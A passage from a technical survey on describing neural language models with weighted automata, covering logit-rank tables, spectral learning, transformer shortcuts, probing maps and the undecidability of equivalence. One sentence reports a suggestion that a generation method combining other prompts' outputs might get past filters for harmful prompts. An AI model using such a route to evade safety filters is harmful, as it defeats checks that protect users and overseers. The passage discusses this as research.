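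Dai and colleagues found more direct evidence for a finite window in a small transformer they trained on a single process with three states and three tokens. One layer with one attention head was enough. The head attended mostly to the last six tokens, and a linear probe could read the recent tokens from the activations after attention. When they combined this probe with the best linear predictor for an eight-token window, the result nearly matched the network's own output weights. The network's final predictions agreed even better with the non-linear predictor, which has an entry for each combination of tokens. Attention apparently collects the tokens as separate terms, and the feedforward layer then computes their combined effect.

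Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in Mess3, although they described it as belief updating, while Dai and colleagues described it as an n-gram predictor. The same activations can fit both descriptions. In Mess3 with x = 0.15, a token's contribution to the attention sum falls below 3% of its original size after six steps. If we ignore contributions that small, the sum is a linear function of the last six tokens.

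## Rank tests and automaton approximations for large language models

Probing for beliefs requires a known hidden process, which ordinary text lacks. Researchers can instead fill in a Hankel table for any language model, using only the model's outputs, and measure the table's rank. A low rank would mean that a small linear recurrent model reproduces those outputs, whatever the language model's architecture.

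### A table of logits

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) filled such a table with logits. They call the prefixes histories and the suffixes futures. The table has a row for every history h and a column for every pair of a future f and a next token z. The entry is the mean-centred logit of z after the text hf, which is the log-probability of z minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their centred logits are 1.1 and −1.1. Each entry depends only on the string hfz, so this is a Hankel table for a single function, which maps a string to the centred logit of its last token.

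With 10,000 futures and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single row would have a billion entries, so for each future they kept only the 50 most probable tokens after that future alone. The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, or 5 billion entries. Tables with 200 tokens per future, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

The models were four transformers (OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama and Gemma with 1 billion each) and a Mamba model with 1.4 billion. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. A history was the first 50 to 200 characters of a passage, and a future was the end of a passage from a different text, so the joined strings usually change topic in the middle. If a model's predictions did not depend on the history, its table would have identical rows and therefore rank 1. Golowich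 and colleagues used this case as a baseline. For OLMo-7b, the approximations of rank 5 to 500 were closer to the model's predictions than the baseline was, so the predictions do depend on the histories.

### How fast the singular values fall

The tables are only approximately low rank. For OLMo-7b on Wikipedia text, the i-th singular value is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.536, and for most other models and texts the exponent is also slightly above 0.5.

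The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values it leaves out. If the exponent is above 0.5, this sum stays bounded however large the table becomes, so some fixed rank achieves any given relative error. Below 0.5, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the table. An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of 0.374, so training produces the faster decay of the singular values. In OLMo-1b, the error of low-rank approximations dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly.

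However, the measured exponents are only just above the threshold. If the singular values kept falling at the rate measured for OLMo-7b, the squared error would shrink as 1/r^0.072, and halving it would take about 15,000 times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. They extrapolate from the tables they measured to argue that the complete table has low rank. The divergence between each low-rank approximation's predictions and the model's followed nearly the same curve for tables with up to 16 times fewer entries.

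They also compare the tables with random numbers. In a table of independent Gaussian numbers with 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns, all singular values lie between about 600 and 810, whereas those of OLMo-7b fall by a factor of about 40 between the first and the thousandth. The untrained network is a fairer comparison, because any model that treats similar texts similarly will have related rows and so will easily beat the random baseline.

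### Why a small output layer does not force a low rank

A transformer computes its next-token logits by multiplying its last hidden vector by a fixed matrix. If the hidden vector has D entries, the table for the empty future alone has rank at most D, a limit called the softmax bottleneck. Natural text may fit within this limit. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that a logit table of rank 2,560 matched the next-token frequencies in a sample of text far better than any of the trained models, including one with 2,560 hidden dimensions. It is not yet known whether this holds for larger samples.

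For longer futures, the output layer does not limit the rank in this way, because the hidden vector after hf can depend on h and f in any way. Suppose D = 1 and the single hidden number is 1 if the future repeats the history exactly and 0 otherwise. For histories and futures of ten bits, the table of these numbers is the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix, which has rank 1,024 even though the output layer has only one dimension. The fast decay in trained models is therefore evidence about how they combine earlier and later text.

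### Linear relations between histories

If a table has low rank, many of its rows are approximately weighted sums of other rows. Golowich and colleagues tested whether these relations depend on the chosen futures. They built a second table for OLMo-1b with the same histories but with nonsense futures, made by shuffling the tokens of all the original futures. They then compared the column spaces of the two tables' best rank-r approximations. The two spaces shared far more directions than random spaces of the same dimension would.

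The column spaces for different trained models also overlapped strongly. In an exact linear model, the column space determines the state vectors up to a change of basis, so this overlap suggests that the models distinguish histories in similar ways. The overlap could arise even if the models' mechanisms differ, because any competent model should treat related texts alike. In one table, for example, the row for a text about a Nigerian airstrip was closest to the row for a text about a Canadian air base.

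A further experiment generated text for one prompt from the model's outputs on other prompts. First, regression finds weights v(h) for which the target prompt's row is close to the weighted sum of the other histories' rows. To choose each new token, the procedure then:

1. appends the tokens generated so far to every history h and runs the model on each of these strings;
2. adds up the resulting logits with the weights v(h);
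3. applies the softmax and samples a token.

The weights stay the same throughout, which is exactly correct for a linear model. If the target's state vector is the sum of v(h)x(h), where x(h) is the state vector after h, then multiplying both sides by A(z) gives the corresponding equation after the token z, with the same weights. A non-linear update would generally not preserve this relation, so the experiment tests whether the model behaves linearly over several tokens.

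Golowich and colleagues tested the procedure on OLMo-1b with 40,000 histories from Wikipedia and 50 target prompts, generating 15 tokens at a time. Its predictions were closer to the model's than those of three baselines: the model with only five tokens of context, an earlier training checkpoint, and the same procedure with weights fitted to the first next-token prediction alone. This last version did well on the first token but soon became inaccurate. Replacing the histories and the futures used for fitting with shuffled tokens generally increased the error, but it stayed below that of the baselines. The generated texts usually reflected the prompt, though some were not natural continuations. For example, a prompt about a radio station in Oklahoma led to the phrase "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio".

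They suggest that such a method might get past filters for harmful prompts. As tested, it could not hide the prompt completely, because fitting the weights required running the model on the target prompt followed by thousands of futures. They expect that another model could supply the weights but did not try it. The method also needs 40,000 runs of the model for every token.

### The equivalent linear model

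The theorem behind these experiments concerns a variant of the input switched affine network of Foerster and colleagues, in which the matrices may depend on the position t as well as on the token. The network draws the token zₜ from softmax(Bₜxₜ₋₁) and then updates its state:

xₜ = A(zₜ, t) xₜ₋₁.

Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over sequences of T tokens has this form with d dimensions if and only if, for every t up to T, the table pairing all histories of length t with all futures that fit in the remaining T − t tokens has rank at most d.

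The proof applies the argument for the Hankel rank theorem to each length separately. It requires centred logits, because the average of the logits is linear in the state, but the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is not.

Since each length has its own table, the matrices vary with time. One can make them constant by dividing the state into T blocks and moving its contents to the next block at every step, but this takes Td dimensions. For d = 500 and texts of 1,000 tokens, that is 500,000 dimensions. If a single table for histories of all lengths has rank d, which is a stronger condition, the construction behind the Hankel rank theorem gives constant matrices with only d dimensions. The experiments mixed histories of different lengths, so they are relevant to this condition too. But both results require an exact rank, and Golowich and colleagues leave the approximate case open.

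### Low rank in logits is not low rank in probabilities

As with switched networks, a small automaton for the logits does not imply a small one for the probabilities. Suppose a model emits two random bits and then repeats them, getting each bit right with probability 0.9. The table below shows the sum of the centred logits for each two-bit future, with the future's probability in brackets.

| History | Future 00 | Future 01 | Future 10 | Future 11 |
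|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2.2 (0.81) | 0 (0.09) | 0 (0.09) | −2.2 (0.01) |
| 01 | 0 (0.09) | 2.2 (0.81) | −2.2 (0.01) | 0 (0.09) |
| 10 | 0 (0.09) | −2.2 (0.01) | 2.2 (0.81) | 0 (0.09) |
| 11 | −2.2 (0.01) | 0 (0.09) | 0 (0.09) | 2.2 (0.81) |

In the logit matrix, the fourth row is the negative of the first and the third is the negative of the second, so the rank is 2. In the probability matrix, no row is a linear combination of the others, so the rank is 4. For ten bits, the logit matrix has rank 10 and the probability matrix has rank 1,024. A weighted automaton therefore needs at least 1,024 dimensions to compute the probabilities of these strings, although a ten-dimensional state is enough for the logits.

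Earlier work assumed that the table of probabilities, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, has low rank. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) gave an efficient algorithm that learns any such distribution from queries, including those of hidden Markov models. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) argue in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that real language models do not meet this assumption. They say that texts that are likely after one history are practically never likely after another, so the rows hardly overlap and cannot be combinations of each other. They describe this as easy to verify but give no measurements.

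### Learning a model from its logits

The main result of this second paper, from December 2025, is a polynomial-time algorithm for learning any model with approximately low logit rank. The algorithm can submit any prefix and receive the exact logits of all possible next tokens. Samples alone would not be enough. Suppose the last bit of a string is the parity of an unknown subset of the earlier bits, with occasional errors. This model has a logit rank of only 2, but cryptographers assume that no efficient algorithm can learn the subset from samples.

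The algorithm keeps a table of histories and futures for each position. Like L*, it extends its tables whenever its predictions disagree with the model's. Each disagreement reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional space, so the number of additions per position is roughly proportional to d. A further step bounds the weights of the histories, which could otherwise grow exponentially with the length of the text. The algorithm produces a procedure for sampling text, which need not be a switched network with d dimensions.

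The guarantee assumes a far better approximation than real models offer. For a useful result, the average error of the rank-d approximation must be below d^−9.5, before counting further factors for text length and vocabulary size. In OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured an error that shrinks roughly as d^−0.1. At d = 500, ignoring constant factors, the required error is about 10⁻²⁶, while the measured trend gives about 0.5. The bound on the number of queries is also too large to be practical, exceeding 10⁵⁶ for texts of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, d = 100 and a final error of 0.1.

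A simplified version did produce text when it was run on TinyStories-8M, a model of children's stories with 8 million parameters. It learned a model of rank 4,000, and one of that model's stories is about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". A single transition matrix with 4,000 dimensions has 16 million entries, twice the number of parameters in the original network, so a "low rank" model here can still be large and hard to read.

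### Attention as running sums

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to derive an automaton from the transformer's architecture. They rewrite attention as a recurrent network and apply spectral learning to that network. Their transformer has a single attention layer and no feedforward layer.

At position n, attention compares a query vector qₙ with the key vector kᵢ of every token so far and gives token i the weight wᵢ = exp(qₙ·kᵢ). The output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors vᵢ. One can compute this average token by token by storing the total weight W and the current average m:

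Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ, mᵢ = (Wᵢ₋₁mᵢ₋₁ + wᵢvᵢ)/Wᵢ.

If two tokens have the weights 1 and 3 and the values 4 and 8, m goes from 4 to (4 + 24)/4 = 7, the correct average. The paper uses the same recurrence but stores the logarithm of W. Its output formula then mistakenly divides m by W again, which would give 1.75, even though m is already the average.

A more serious problem is that every weight contains qₙ, the query of the last position. When the next token arrives, the query changes, and so do the weights of all earlier tokens, so the network must recompute its sums from the first token. It is therefore a recurrent network only for one fixed position, and its state after i tokens is not a summary of the prefix that it can reuse at later positions.

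This problem can be fixed for the small transformer because it has no position codes. Its query depends only on the current token, so a network could keep separate sums of wᵢ and wᵢvᵢ for every token in the vocabulary. Each new token adds fixed amounts to these sums, so together with a constant 1 they form the state vector of a weighted automaton. In a transformer with several layers, queries and keys in later layers depend on the whole prefix, so a fixed set of sums is no longer enough.

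Even with the repair, the final division is not linear. Suppose all weights are equal and v is 1 for b and 0 for a, so the output is the share of b's in the string. For a prefix of i a's and a suffix of one b followed by j a's, the output is 1/(i + j + 1). These values form another Cauchy matrix, so the Hankel matrix has infinite rank and no finite weighted automaton computes this function exactly.

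### Spectral learning up to a length bound

The second step can therefore give only an approximation. Agarwal and colleagues apply the usual spectral algorithm, using all strings of up to θ tokens as both prefixes and suffixes, and keep the r largest singular values. They state that if the table has rank exactly r, the automaton is correct on all strings of up to θ tokens.

A function on strings of a single letter shows that this is not enough. Let the empty string, a and aa have the value 1, and let aaa have the value 5. With θ = 1, the table contains only ones and has rank 1. The shifted table for the letter a contains 1, 1, 1 and 5, which the spectral formula averages to get A(a) = 2. The automaton then gives the string a the value 2 instead of 1. The usual condition that the finite table has the same rank as the infinite one is missing. Their bound for approximate tables has the same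 gap, because it would give an error of zero here. Their bound on the total error also leaves out the automaton's values on strings longer than θ, which double with every letter in this example.

The table grows exponentially with θ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, and the method needs another table of that size for every token. Agarwal and colleagues call this a fundamental bottleneck and did not run the method on real transformers. Golowich and colleagues avoided the bottleneck by sampling the rows and columns, but this gave up guarantees about the strings they left out.

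### Testing whether two distributions agree

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a test of whether a language model's outputs follow the distribution Q of a given weighted automaton. The test uses only samples from the model. It first chooses a length θ such that strings longer than θ have a total probability below ε/3 under Q. If more than ε/3 of the model's samples are longer than θ, the test rejects. Otherwise it applies a known test for distributions over finite sets to the strings of up to θ tokens.

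The test is supposed to accept whenever the distance between the distributions (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is below ε, and to reject whenever it is above ε. No test with a fixed number of samples can do this, because a distance just below ε and one just above it are practically indistinguishable. The finite test the paper relies on separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε and has no guarantee for distances in between. A sound version would need a similar gap.

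The number of samples the test needs grows almost in proportion to the number of strings of up to θ tokens. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens and θ = 10, there are about 10⁴⁷ such strings. The test is therefore practical only for small alphabets and short strings.

### Transformers that simulate weighted automata

Results in the opposite direction, from automata to transformers, are firmer. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* that for every weighted automaton and every length T, some transformer outputs the automaton's state vector after each prefix of any string of T symbols. The transformer's number of layers grows with the logarithm of T.

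The construction regroups the matrix products, as Mohri's design does. In every layer, each position fetches the product stored at an earlier position and multiplies it by its own. This doubles the number of symbols that each product covers, so six layers cover 64 symbols. Such a transformer computes the automaton's state vector only at the end, so a search for that vector in the earlier layers could fail.

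| | Exact simulation | Approximate simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | each position selects one other | ordinary softmax |
| Other layers | multiply two vectors directly | ordinary feedforward |
| Number of layers | order of log T | order of log T |
| Vector at each position | order of n² | order of n² |
| Width of the other layers | order of n² | order of n⁴ |

In the approximate version, the size does not depend on the desired precision. The number of layers depends on T, whereas a real transformer has the same number for every text. This dependence is probably unavoidable for some automata. Mohri notes that softmax attention with a fixed number of layers stays within a class of circuits called TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe is too weak to track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects.

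Rizvi and colleagues also tested whether training finds such solutions by training transformers directly on the state vectors of ten automata from the PAutomaC competition. The automata had 6 to 15 states, and the strings had 64 symbols, a length for which the theory suggests about six layers. Two automata needed two layers to bring the mean squared error below 0.001, two needed six, and two needed eight. For the other four, including the smallest automaton, with six states, no transformer with up to ten layers succeeded.

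## What a match with an automaton does and does not explain

The transformers that Rizvi and colleagues constructed multiply an automaton's matrices in pairs, so they compute its output at every position without moving through its states one at a time. An analyst who described such a network as moving from state to state would predict every output correctly but misunderstand how the network computes it.

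### Shortcuts that skip the steps

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that reproduces an automaton's states on strings of length T with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. This definition allows enormous lookup tables, so Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T. Every automaton has such a shortcut with about log T layers, built by composing its transitions in pairs. Automata whose reversible part is solvable also have shortcuts whose number of layers does not depend on T.

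The fixed-depth shortcuts rest on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes. It splits such an automaton into counters that wrap around and memory cells that an input can reset, arranged so that each part can use the states of the parts before it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use the shuffling of three objects as a small example. Every shuffle is a rotation, a swap or a combination of the two. A network can first compute, for all positions at once, whether the number of swaps so far is even or odd. It can then add up the rotations modulo 3, with a minus sign for those that follow an odd number of swaps, because a swap reverses the direction of later rotations. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the same scheme in a proof. One block of layers computes the running products for one part of the automaton,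 a feedforward network uses them to look up the next part's inputs, and another block of layers then handles that part. Such a network computes the states of one part after another instead of updating the whole state after each symbol, as the automaton does.

Training finds shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random strings of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every automaton, the best model from 20 runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly on new strings from the same source.

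Parity shows why the difference matters. A transformer can compute parity with one layer, because attention can add up the 1s and the feedforward network can then convert the count into "odd" or "even". The network has to learn this conversion separately for each count. In a string of 100 random bits, more than 70 are 1s only about once in 60,000 strings, so training provides almost no examples of the right answer for 71. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s in the test strings, the transformers' accuracy fell and varied with the number of 1s, as we would expect if they were counting. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. LSTMs made no errors in either test. The parity automaton correctly describes the transformers' behavior on familiar strings, but it can't be used to predict these errors because it doesn't track the number of 1s.

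To examine the mechanism more closely, Li and colleagues trained language models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to give the arrangement of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100. At each layer, they tested whether a linear probe could read the current arrangement from the activations. They also changed the first shuffle, restored the layer's original activations at all positions up to some point, and checked whether the original answer came back.

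A network that updates the arrangement one shuffle at a time would need a new layer for every shuffle, so the probe's accuracy would rise in proportion to depth. If the network combines shuffles in pairs, layer l covers 2ˡ shuffles and the accuracy rises exponentially. The trained models showed the exponential pattern. Some also computed in their early layers whether the number of swaps was even or odd, and these models did worse on long sequences. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step updating or of the fixed-depth method, although a fixed-depth method exists for three objects. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different mechanisms, though both kinds solved the task. Li and colleagues add that each pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of its mechanism.

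Automata theory can accommodate much of this objection. After three rounds of pairwise multiplication, the vector at position t describes the last eight shuffles. In the linear form, this is the product A(xₜ) … A(xₜ₋₇). Most positions lack the state vector but do have the matrix of a substring, which belongs to the same automaton. An analyst should therefore search a transformer for substring matrices as well as state vectors.

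### Maps that can match anything

Any such search needs a map from activations to the automaton's quantities. If the map can be any function, its existence is uninformative, as the regression method of Okudono and colleagues illustrates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions have the same problem, even though they test what the network does with its activations.

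Their test works like that of Grant and colleagues. An analyst applies an invertible map to the activations of one layer, copies the coordinates that stand for a variable of the proposed algorithm from another run, and reverses the map. The score is the share of trials in which the network gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same replacement. If the map can be any invertible function, some map achieves a perfect score for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

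- the possible inputs are countable, as strings are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some vector of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's variables in order;
- the network solves the task.

This is because each vector of activations identifies its input, so the map itself can compute whatever values the algorithm assigns to that input. After the replacement, the reversed map only has to return some vector that leads to the desired output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists.

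In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned this task, yet a flexible map aligned them perfectly with an algorithm that solves it. It did the same for models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. The score of linear maps instead rose roughly with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

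The number of adjustable coefficients explains much of the difference. A linear map with a constant term, from 64 activations to one coordinate of a state vector, has 65 coefficients. It can fit arbitrary targets on about 65 prefixes, but it will fail on 10,000 unless the network's activations are already suitably arranged. This safeguard is weaker in large models. With 4,096 activations, a linear map can fit arbitrary targets on about 4,097 prefixes, so a good fit means little until the map is tested on other prefixes.

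Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust linear maps more but could not justify this formally. For weighted automata, the uniqueness of the minimal automaton partly justifies this preference. Two minimal automata for the same function always differ by an invertible linear map, so a linear map allows for exactly the differences that can exist between them. A more flexible map can also turn one function's state vectors into those of a different function. This is a reason to call a linear match a match with the automaton, but not to expect networks to store things linearly.

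### What linear maps miss

Some networks do not. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. All the networks learned to do this, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without error. To find out how a network stored the sequence, the researchers tried to replace single tokens in its hidden state so that it would repeat the altered sequence. The table shows how often this worked, as a percentage.

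| Assumed storage | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Same directions at every position, different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The small networks store each token in the same direction regardless of its position, and encode the position in the length of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. The hidden state is the sum of these vectors, and the network can read only the largest. It outputs that token, receives it back as the next input, and subtracts its vector, which exposes the next one. Csordás and colleagues count 300 directions if each token had a separate direction at each position, too many for 64 units. Neither linear probes nor an ordinary non-linear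 probe that tried to read all the tokens at once could recover the sequence from these hidden states.

Here "non-linear" describes how the tokens are decoded from the state, not necessarily how they are stored. Suppose the state consists of a vector h and a number c. When the network reads the token x, it replaces h with h + c·e(x), where e(x) is the token's direction, and then multiplies c by a constant below 1. Both changes are linear in (h, c), so this idealised onion is a weighted automaton. It resembles the binary-number machine, whose second coordinate stores all the digits of a string at different scales. A linear probe could find this automaton's state vector, even though no linear probe could find the token in the second position. The success of a linear search therefore depends on what the analyst looks for as well as on the network.

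The last column of the table also shows that a high success rate for one description does not exclude a different one. In the network with 1,024 units, replacing tokens along separate directions always worked, but the onion method also worked in 94% of cases. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the onion method is flexible enough to imitate storage along separate directions.

### No general certificate

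An analyst who has extracted an automaton would like proof that it agrees with the network on every string. For two weighted automata, it is enough to check strings up to a known length, and Kiefer's method does this efficiently. Weights make the problem easier. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete for non-deterministic automata without weights, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory.

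For recurrent networks, no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* for single-layer networks with rational weights, max(0, ·) as the non-linear function and a softmax that predicts the next symbol. They relied on a 1995 result by Siegelmann and Sontag that such networks can simulate any computer program. The alphabet needs only one letter, a, and each a runs the simulated program for one more step. While the program runs, the network gives probability 1/2 each to another a and to the end of the string. If the program stops, these probabilities change at that step. A string of n a's therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n if and only if the program never stops, and no algorithm can decide whether a program stops for all programs.

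Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that an automaton with a single state also gives a string of n a's the value 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Therefore no algorithm can, in general, decide whether a network agrees with even this automaton, or compute any distance between networks and automata. In their slides *Recurrent Neural Language Models and Weighted Automata* (2021), they state the result for consistent networks, whose string probabilities sum to one. The network in the argument above is consistent whether or not the program stops, because at most one of its predictions differs from even odds.

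| Question | Strings of any length | Strings up to a length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Do the network's string probabilities sum to one? | undecidable | does not apply |
| Do the network and an automaton agree on every string? | undecidable, even for consistent networks | decidable, but EXP-hard |
| Could a network with fewer units compute the same function? | undecidable | not studied |
| Does some string have a probability above c? | undecidable; decidable for consistent networks | NP-complete for consistent networks |
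| Do a consistent network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on some string? | decidable | NP-hard |

A simple algorithm answers the last question. It lists strings and adds up their probabilities under each model until both totals exceed 1 − c. Every remaining string then has a probability below c in both models, so the models can't differ by more than c on any of them. For c = 0.01, the search stops once the listed strings cover more than 99% of the probability under each model. The search always ends, but it may take extremely long. Chen and colleagues proved that there is no computable upper bound, based on a consistent network's size, on the length of its most probable string.

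Limiting string length makes the problems decidable but not easy. The EXP-hardness comes from limits that are short to write down but very large, such as 2¹⁰⁰. With a one-letter alphabet and a limit of 1,000, there are only 1,001 strings to check. NP-hardness is a bigger problem in practice. Marzouk and de la Higuera translate a logical formula with n variables into an automaton that reads strings of n bits, each representing one assignment of true and false. Finding the largest difference between this automaton and a given network then amounts to determining whether any assignment makes the formula true. The network in this proof has two units and no memory, so the difficulty comes entirely from the automaton, which adds up many paths.

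These results rule out a method that works for every network, but useful guarantees are still possible and can be easy to get for particular families. A linear second-order network, for example, is already a weighted automaton, so one can compare it exactly with another weighted automaton. The proofs of undecidability also require numbers of unlimited precision. A real network has finitely many possible hidden states, although 64 units with 16 bits each allow 2¹⁰²⁴ of them. The proofs cover networks with the activation function max(0, ·). Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether agreement is also undecidable for the sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent, which LSTMs and GRUs use.

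Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If the two models agree on 3,000 strings drawn at random from some source, then with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than 0.1% of all strings from that source. This bound does not apply to strings from other sources.

### Size and readability

A weighted automaton has a separate matrix for every token, so one with 100 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 500 million matrix entries. Replacing an Elman network with the same dimension and vocabulary by this automaton would give the reader about a hundred times as many numbers.

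The individual weights are also harder to interpret than those of the small machines that motivate the comparison. In a probabilistic automaton, one can follow the heaviest path and ignore the rest. If weights can be negative, a path with weight 1,000 may have almost no effect because another with weight −999 nearly cancels it. A dense matrix also links every state to every other, so a diagram of circles and arrows is uninformative. Marzouk and de la Higuera describe the choice between types of automaton as a trade-off between expressiveness and readability. General weighted automata can express the most, deterministic probabilistic ones are the easiest to read but can express the least, and probabilistic automata fall in between. When spectral learning produces a probabilistic automaton, its weights can no longer be read as probabilities.

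One reply is to look for a basis in which most entries are zero. For parity, Llarena could find readable weights partly because a change of basis has four free numbers and the machine has only twelve weights. With 100 dimensions, a change of basis has 10,000 free numbers, but the same change applies to all 50,000 matrices, so it can in general set only about 10,000 of their 500 million entries to zero. If an analyst found a basis in which nearly all the entries are zero, the sparsity would be a property of the function rather than a by-product of the search, which it can be for parity.

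Grouping words also helps. If the 50,000 tokens fell into 50 classes, with one matrix per class, 500,000 entries would remain. If each column also had only one non-zero entry, as in a deterministic automaton, there would be 5,000 non-zero entries. Non-negative factors are another option, though they sometimes require extra dimensions. Nobody can know in advance whether a network's function allows any of these simplifications.

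Another reply is that an analyst can calculate with an automaton without reading it. Suppose the analyst wants to know how much each token contributed to an output. Shapley values, a method from game theory, measure this by revealing the tokens one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change that each token makes. Random tokens replace those not yet revealed. For a network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, hiding ten tokens means averaging over about 10⁴⁷ strings.

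For a weighted automaton, the average over one hidden token only requires the average matrix

Ā = Σ p(σ)A(σ),

where p(σ) is the probability of drawing the token σ and the draws are independent. Multiplication of matrices distributes over addition, so putting Ā in every hidden position gives the exact average over all combinations at once.

The sum over sets of revealed tokens is also manageable. To find the contribution of position i, one uses A(xᵢ) − Ā there and zA(xⱼ) + Ā at every other position j, where z is a placeholder. In the expanded product, the coefficient of zᵏ adds up the changes for all sets of k revealed tokens. Call it cₖ. The Shapley value in a string of n tokens is then

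Σ cₖ · k!(n − k − 1)!/n!,

summed over k from 0 to n − 1. The work grows polynomially with the length of the string, although the number of sets doubles with every additional token.

In the parity machine with outputs +1 and −1, Ā is 0 for fair random bits, so the average output is 0 until every bit is known. Each bit of the string 11 therefore contributes 1/2, which is reasonable because knowing one bit without the other gives no information about the parity. These values are exact for the automaton, but they hold for the network only if it also agrees with the automaton on the strings with random replacements, most of which look nothing like ordinary text.

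### Familiar inputs and new ones

Agreement on ordinary strings does not reliably predict agreement on unusual ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of brackets, nested at most ten deep. The second layer finds the most recent open bracket by comparing vectors called keys and queries. They simplified these vectors with tools also used to extract automata, either keeping only the main singular directions or replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the network with the simplified vectors.

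With just four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. But it often disagreed with the original on new patterns of the same depth, where the original was still almost always right. An analyst who studied only the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification had the opposite effect. When Friedman and colleagues made each position attend only to its best match, the network became slightly more accurate than the original on strings with brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original got about 75% of the closing brackets right. Someone who studied only this version would have missed some of the original network's failures. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the simplified and original versions of larger models that complete computer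 code, especially where the task requires a precise rule, such as matching brackets.

Singular directions and clusters depend on the strings used to compute them. The simplification drops a direction that hardly varies on those strings, even if the network depends on it for others. The remedy is to test the extracted automaton on strings that differ systematically from those used to build it, for example in nesting depth, length or number of 1s.

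Influences from far back in a sequence are particularly easy to lose. In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) calculated how many dimensions a linear memory needs to forecast a series of numbers. The best forecast gives the value j steps back a weight of c/jᵅ, with α above 1. A linear memory with r dimensions produces weights of the form uᵀAʲ⁻¹v, which are the values of a weighted automaton over a one-letter alphabet. No finite automaton produces c/jᵅ exactly, so the number of dimensions needed depends on how quickly the error shrinks as r grows.

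Song proved that the smallest possible error with r dimensions falls roughly as e to the power −√r, up to constants in the exponent. The necessary number of dimensions therefore grows with the square of log(1/error), so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes only about four times as many. The logit tables of Golowich and colleagues need far more dimensions to approximate. Slowly fading influence alone may not explain why language needs so many. In Song's series, past values simply add up, whereas words change one another's meaning.

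Song's results also show that average accuracy reveals little about long memory. For a standard family of series with long memory, the error variance of a forecaster that uses only the last L values exceeds the minimum possible by a fraction of about d²/L, where d, between 0 and 1/2, measures the strength of the memory. With d = 0.4 and L = 100, the difference is 0.16%. An automaton that uses only the last 100 values could therefore pass almost any test of average accuracy on such a series and still misrepresent the original model's memory.

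### Grades of evidence

The evidence that a network works like a given automaton comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Equal outputs.** The network and the automaton agree on a stated set of strings. The automaton can then stand in for the network on similar strings. Transformers that count before deciding parity pass this test on familiar strings, so it says nothing about the mechanism. It is worth more if the set includes long strings and combinations that are rare in training.

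2. **Decodable states.** A simple map, fitted on some prefixes, recovers the automaton's states on others. The automaton should have several states with the same current output, since otherwise accuracy alone may produce the result. The same kind of map should fail on an untrained network. A pass shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, as Dai and colleagues found for beliefs in the early layers of language models.

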